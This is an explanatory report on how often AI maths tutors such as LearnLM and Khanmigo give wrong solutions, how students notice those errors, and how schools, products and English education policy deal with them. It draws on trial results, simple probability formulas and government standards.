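The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% when it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Most of the larger edits had little to do with wrong mathematics. The most common reason for editing was pace (44.3% of edited drafts), often because LearnLM kept asking for explanations after the student had got the answer and wanted to move on. Tutors made the facts or context clearer in 33.6% and changed the tone in 19.5%.

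When the tutors later reviewed their edits, they identified five factual errors. Only one was mathematical, a draft that gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. In three others, LearnLM got a detail of the conversation wrong, such as which option the student had chosen. In the fifth, it wrote "triangle" in Chinese characters in an English sentence.

Eedi's reported error rate of 0.1% comes from five errors in 3,617 drafts, but the tutors searched only the 926 drafts they had changed. The count omits any wrong message that a tutor approved during the lesson, so 0.1% is a minimum. It is also unclear how closely tutors read the drafts once most had turned out to be fine. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of tutors chose being able to support several students at once, which leaves less attention for each message.

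The learning results were good. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers after each kind of help.

| Help | Same question again | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most interesting because the next unit covered a new topic, so the student could not just repeat an answer from the chat. LearnLM led the human tutors there by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. This result is promising, but it comes from one short trial run by the companies that made the model and the platform.

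The trial also compared a teacher working alone with a teacher and a model together, not with a model alone. *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, by the British writing-assessment organisation No More Marking, calls the trial the best study of its kind so far but points out that the supervisors removed the errors they found. The results therefore don't show how those errors would have affected students. At the measured error rate, a student who exchanged 50 messages with the tutor in each of five lessons a week for 35 weeks would see about 12 errors a year.

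Human review is easiest when many students will use the same solution. A teacher who spends 38 seconds on a worked example can give it to a whole class, but nobody can read every private chat before the student does. No More Marking says that a class often corrects its teacher, because two or three puzzled students put up their hands. A student alone with a chatbot has no classmates to help catch mistakes.

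## How schools and tutoring products deal with remaining errors

If 2% of a model's solutions are wrong, a student who reads 20 of them has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one wrong solution. Checks lower the error rate but rarely bring it to zero, so schools and companies also have to decide how to present solutions, how many errors to tolerate, and when students should use AI.

### What an error rate means for one student

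Let e be the share of solutions that are wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance of meeting at least one among N solutions is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

With N = 20, this comes to about 33% at an error rate of 2% and about 2% at 0.1%. The number of errors a student misses also depends on d, the chance of noticing a wrong solution. On average it is

e × N × (1 − d).

A student who reads 20 solutions a week for 35 weeks reads 700 in a school year. Estimates of d vary widely, so the table uses two. The low estimate, 15%, is the average chance that learners reported a statistics chatbot's errors, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. The high estimate, 92%, is the share of wrong physics solutions that engineering students rejected in Deutsch and Oca's study.

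| Error rate | Chance of a wrong solution in one week | Wrong solutions in a year | Missed if d = 15% | Missed if d = 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 14 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

These error rates are examples, not measurements of a particular model. GPT-4o's results on Gupta and colleagues' algebra problems are compatible with an error rate of 2%. The strongest models of late 2026 may well make errors on 0.1% or fewer of routine exercises, but confirming that would require testing them on thousands.

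Reducing errors is more dependable than training students to spot them. Suppose a product gets 0.1% of its solutions wrong and its users notice 15% of the errors. They would then miss errors in 0.085% of solutions. If the error rate were 2%, users would have to notice about 96% of the errors to reach the same figure.

The averages can also understate the number of missed errors, because a model's errors probably cluster in the topics where students are least able to notice them. Suppose half of the 700 solutions are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% and a 90% chance that a student notices an error, and the other half are hard, with an error rate of 3.8% and a 30% chance of noticing. The average error rate is 2% and the average chance of noticing is 60%, so the formula gives 5.6 missed errors. Calculating each half separately gives 9.4, nearly all of them in the hard topics.

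### Shorter answers, expressed doubt and warnings

A company can try to help learners notice errors by changing how its chatbot writes. Li and colleagues tested two such changes in their 2026 follow-up study with people learning a science or mathematics subject. One chatbot gave shorter replies and another always expressed uncertainty.

The shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. A reader can sometimes catch a fallacy without knowing the right answer, because the argument doesn't hold together, and a short reply has less to check. A missing t² also breaks the argument, but a reader has to do some algebra to see it, so the benefit may not extend to simplification errors.

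The chatbot that always sounded unsure made learners less likely to adopt wrong replies, but its effects on learning were mixed. This is roughly what one would expect when every reply carries the same warning. Suppose 20 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, and constant doubt leads a student to discard an extra 100 at random. The student avoids two wrong solutions but loses 98 correct ones. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and help people keep learning when they stop relying on the chatbot.

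A more credible signal would appear mainly on solutions that are likely to be wrong. A product could flag a solution when several attempts at the problem disagree, or when two neighbouring lines give different values at t = 2. If the flag appeared on 80% of wrong solutions and 2% of correct ones, it would mark about 36 of the 1,000 solutions, 16 of them wrong. Students would have good reason to recheck flagged solutions and could read the rest without much worry.

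Companies more often rely on a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. In the Tokyo trial by Nagashima and colleagues, such a warning led students to ask for more hints. The hints contained no mistakes, so the trial didn't test whether the warning helps students spot them.

Even the increase in hint requests is less certain than it looks. Only 12 students in each of the seven classes were assigned to see the warning, and they practised for about half an hour in total. The researchers compared three measures of behaviour, and only hint requests differed, with a p-value of 0.02. A simple correction for three comparisons raises that to 0.06, just above the usual threshold. The warning also told students to "think critically" about the guidance, while the other message only asked them to read it carefully, so the mention of mistakes may not have caused the whole difference. Nagashima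 and colleagues acknowledge that students may simply have been overusing hints, and suggest repeating the test with a tutor that does make errors.

Official guidance has also started to cover the tone of AI replies. The Department for Education's product safety standards for English schools and colleges, *Generative AI* (2026), list "absolute, or unjustified confidence" as a form of manipulation, alongside flattery and guilt. The standards also discourage phrases such as "I think", which make software sound like a person. A product that followed both rules would have to express doubt impersonally, perhaps with a note that a particular step has not been checked.

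### How many errors are acceptable?

Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking argues that an AI tutor has to improve on textbooks and older tutoring systems as well as on human tutors. She says those older technologies have error rates at or close to zero, especially from the second edition on. But she does not insist on perfection. She expects that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy will often be as hard as going from nothing to 90%, and she wants schools to work out what a student should do when a chatbot seems to be wrong.

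Christodoulou gives no measured error rate for textbooks, although a very low one is plausible for material that many people have checked. A bigger problem is that correct help can still fail. In the British trial of LearnLM, students who got a pre-written hint were much more likely to answer the same question wrongly again than those who chatted with the supervised model. The hint was the same for everyone, so it could miss what a particular student had misunderstood. Christodoulou makes much the same point about fixed hints.

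Near-zero error is a reasonable standard when a product sets its own exercises, because people or software can check those solutions in advance. The standard is harder to apply to problems that students photograph, which may have no textbook solution.

The case for tolerating rare errors rests on two claims, usually made by different people. The first is that human teachers also make mistakes. Christodoulou thinks an average teacher might make one error in every thousand statements, close to LearnLM's measured rate, but notes that reliable data are lacking. The second concerns access to tutoring. The British government's press release *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (2026) argues that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by about five months, and that wealthier families are far more likely to have it. The release does not say that errors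 are acceptable, and it quotes the education secretary as calling it "non-negotiable" that AI tools be safe and support learning.

A rough calculation shows when access would outweigh errors. Suppose that an unnoticed wrong solution does k times as much harm as a correct solution does good. Access then helps on average as long as k is less than

(1 − e)/(e(1 − d)).

If students have a 15% chance of noticing an error, then at an error rate of 2%, an unnoticed error would have to do about 58 times as much harm as a correct solution does good before the harm outweighed the benefit. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to do almost 1,200 times as much. There was no sign of harm on that scale in the experiments with wrong feedback, so if correct solutions are of real help to students, rare errors are a weak reason to withhold them.

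The argument therefore depends mostly on how much the correct solutions help students. The government's five-month figure comes from evidence on tutoring in general, mostly by human tutors, and Cambridge University Press & Assessment found AI mathematics tuition less effective than human tuition. In the Turkish high school trial, even the guarded tutor, which had the correct solutions, did not raise exam scores. The average also hides which students the errors harm most, since those with little prior knowledge probably miss more of them.

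### Does engagement matter more than accuracy?

Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low think the main obstacle to AI tutoring is now getting students to use it. Their paper *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy during their daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo one click away. It provided hints and questions but not answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 schools included other mathematics software.

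Being in a chosen grade raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. The gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills made more progress, but more frequent chatting made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastery.

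Records from the second year show how 563 students used the tutor. Although 96% of them messaged it at least once, the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained little mathematics:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
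| Minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

Bare answers are hard to interpret, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, because short replies are what a tutor that keeps asking questions invites.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students, Chalkbeat reports. In the same article, Oreopoulos says the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student. The trial supports the claim about low use, but it did not measure whether Khanmigo's replies were correct, so it can't show that accuracy matters less than engagement or that the tutor is accurate enough for a keen student.

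A student who rarely uses a tutor sees few of its errors, so low use partly hides a poor error rate. The median student received help from Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. If they had received help in all of them, their exposure to its errors in those sessions would have been about six times as high. Students may also be less able to spot an error in these sessions, because they have just shown some confusion.

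Khan Academy is now trying to produce this kind of increase. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the redesigned tutor appears automatically after a wrong answer and works through the problem with the student. A student who asks for help before trying gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. Khan also plans to let a correct second attempt with the tutor's help count towards finishing an exercise. This might have persuaded one student in the trial, who demanded the answer because they saw no point in redoing a question already marked wrong.

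Khan writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that all of Khan Academy's school district partners will use the new version this school year. It is uncertain whether the new version will raise engagement. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, during the trial, and the researchers could not detect a change in how often students sent messages. But students may read help that appears on the screen without replying, and they would then see any errors in it.

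Some evidence suggests that building help into practice works better. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, combined AI help after mistakes with a requirement to get three answers in a row right. The gains on a later test were only marginally significant and came mainly from material in the first exercise that students had practised. However, Barshay's later article *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

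Low engagement is mainly a problem for tutors that withhold answers. Many teenagers use general chatbots, and accuracy matters more for them because they may read or copy whole solutions every week. Accuracy could also affect engagement. Christodoulou expects that students who encounter about a dozen errors a year would start to doubt a chatbot even when it was right.

### Teaching first, hints and correction exercises

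Teachers can teach the basics of a topic before letting students use AI for it. Students who know more notice more errors, so this should help them miss fewer. But in the Turkish trial, a teacher reviewed each topic before the practice session, and students with the plain chatbot still did worse on the exam. Students who only want to copy the answer won't check the solution, even if prior teaching has made them better able to.

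Written work in class avoids this problem and lets the teacher see each student's own algebra. In a survey reported by Sarah Schwartz in *Education Week* (*AI Gets Math Wrong Sometimes. How Teachers Deal With Its Shortcomings*, 2024), 43% of teachers and school leaders said students should respond to AI by doing their mathematics in class with pencil and paper. About a third thought schools should teach students how to use AI in assignments. A school could do both, allowing AI for some homework and using class work to check whether a student has picked up a wrong rule.

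Many products give hints instead of full solutions, and the Department for Education standards make this the default for English schools. Under these standards, products should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for a first step or an explanation, and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers when students use the software in place of their own thinking, for example by clicking to reveal a solution or pasting in an answer.

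Giving hints instead of full solutions changes which errors reach a student. A student told to expand the brackets does not see the model's own expansion, so a slip in it may do no harm. The student can also compare their own working with what the tutor writes next. However, a tutor working from a wrong solution can steer a student away from a correct step, as some of the models in Gupta and colleagues' tutoring dialogues did. Hints are also harder to check than worked solutions, because a hint may not include two lines of working that can be compared by substituting the same number into both.

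The standards also discourage complete worked examples by default, although beginners often learn well from them. The standards allow exceptions for specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, but a strict reading could still deny beginners these examples, even though the main problem is students receiving finished answers to their own homework.

Hints are of little use to a student who ignores them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks reward tutors for guiding students step by step, on the assumption that students will cooperate. They examined this assumption in 9,490 chats from nine datasets, and their title describes a mismatch between the benchmarks and real use. Similarly, in the Khanmigo records, the tutor did what its designers wanted, but most students seldom responded with mathematics of their own.

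Some teachers use AI errors in their lessons. David Dai, who teaches eighth-grade mathematics in Mobile, Alabama, told Schwartz that he has students explain how and why a solution went wrong, and encourages them to check AI answers the same way. He also has them photograph problems he writes to see whether an app can solve them. If it can't, the class works out how to set up the problem. Stronger models have presumably made it harder to write problems that apps can't solve since 2024, but students can practise finding errors with any wrong solution, including an old one.

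A tutoring product can also make mistakes on purpose. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode in which the student gives instructions in ordinary language and the AI writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to find. A mathematics tutor could do the same by dropping a sign or power. Planted errors have an advantage over accidental ones because their locations are known, so the software can point out any that the student misses. It would have to do this every time, or the planted errors would only add to the errors the student misses.

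Companies can also fix particular weaknesses. According to Schwartz, a newspaper reported in February 2024 that Khanmigo struggled with basic computation, and Khan Academy later sent numerical problems to a calculator. A calculator will add 3 + 16 correctly, but it will not detect that the 16 should have been 16t². The product would need a computer algebra system or a check by substitution to catch that error.

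### Standards and trials in England

England is testing AI tutors in its schools while it is still developing ways to judge their accuracy. The government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for English, mathematics, science and languages (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, 2026). The tools are for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged about 13 to 15), and teachers supervise the trials. The government aims to make successful tools available nationally from 2027. According to the government web page *AI Classroom Tutors*, eight companies have been selected, though Computer Weekly reported six in June (*Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026).

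The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology states in its procurement record, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, that no established product meets the full specification to a high standard. The companies in the programme and their partner schools are to help design that standard, which the department will share with the rest of the market.

Tools in the programme must meet the Department for Education's safety standards. These require companies to test products with realistic users, test each new version before release, and support their claims with evidence, but they set no maximum error rate for mathematics. If 450,000 pupils each read 700 solutions a year, they would meet 6.3 million wrong ones at a 2% error rate and 315,000 at a 0.1% rate. The standards also require a complaints procedure, but its stated purpose is to resolve safety issues, so a pupil who suspects a sign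 error in a solution may be able to report it only to the teacher.

New national benchmarks are supposed to test accuracy, safety and suitability for each age group. In January 2026 the government promised that the benchmarks would make parents and teachers confident that AI tools were reliable. *AI Classroom Tutors* describes a more limited purpose, which is to check that the technology behind a tool meets minimum standards before a trial. For now, the benchmarks "are not intended to offer insights to schools" on which tools are suitable. The work was still in its discovery phase in July.

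Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports a survey in which only 14% of National Education Union members working in English state schools supported AI tutoring. Tutors fear there will be too little human oversight and have asked the government to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring tools, according to Kenney (2026) in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Teacher supervision partly addresses this concern during the trials, but once hundreds of thousands of pupils use the tools, no teacher will be able to review every message as the tutors in the LearnLM trial did.

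In November 2026 ministers also announced a certification scheme for educational technology, which the Department for Education will run. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that companies may be legally required to take part if too few volunteer. A certificate would be more useful to schools for judging a product's accuracy in mathematics if it included a measured error rate for a named model and setting, since a company can change the model behind a product without renaming the product.

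The government has not published an estimate of how AI errors affect learning. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had assessed the effect of incorrect information in AI resources and tutoring on children's attainment. In *Education*, the education minister Olivia Bailey (2026) cited the safety standards and trials that were producing evidence on attainment, but gave no assessment.

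The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a 2027 trial of Google Gemini's Guided Learning mode for mathematics homework in up to 51 schools. Year 9 pupils will use it for six weeks, and an in-class assessment will compare them with pupils who have their usual homework support. The comparison can show whether the mode helps or harms learning overall. To find out how much its errors contribute, the researchers would also need to save the chats and check the mathematics in them.
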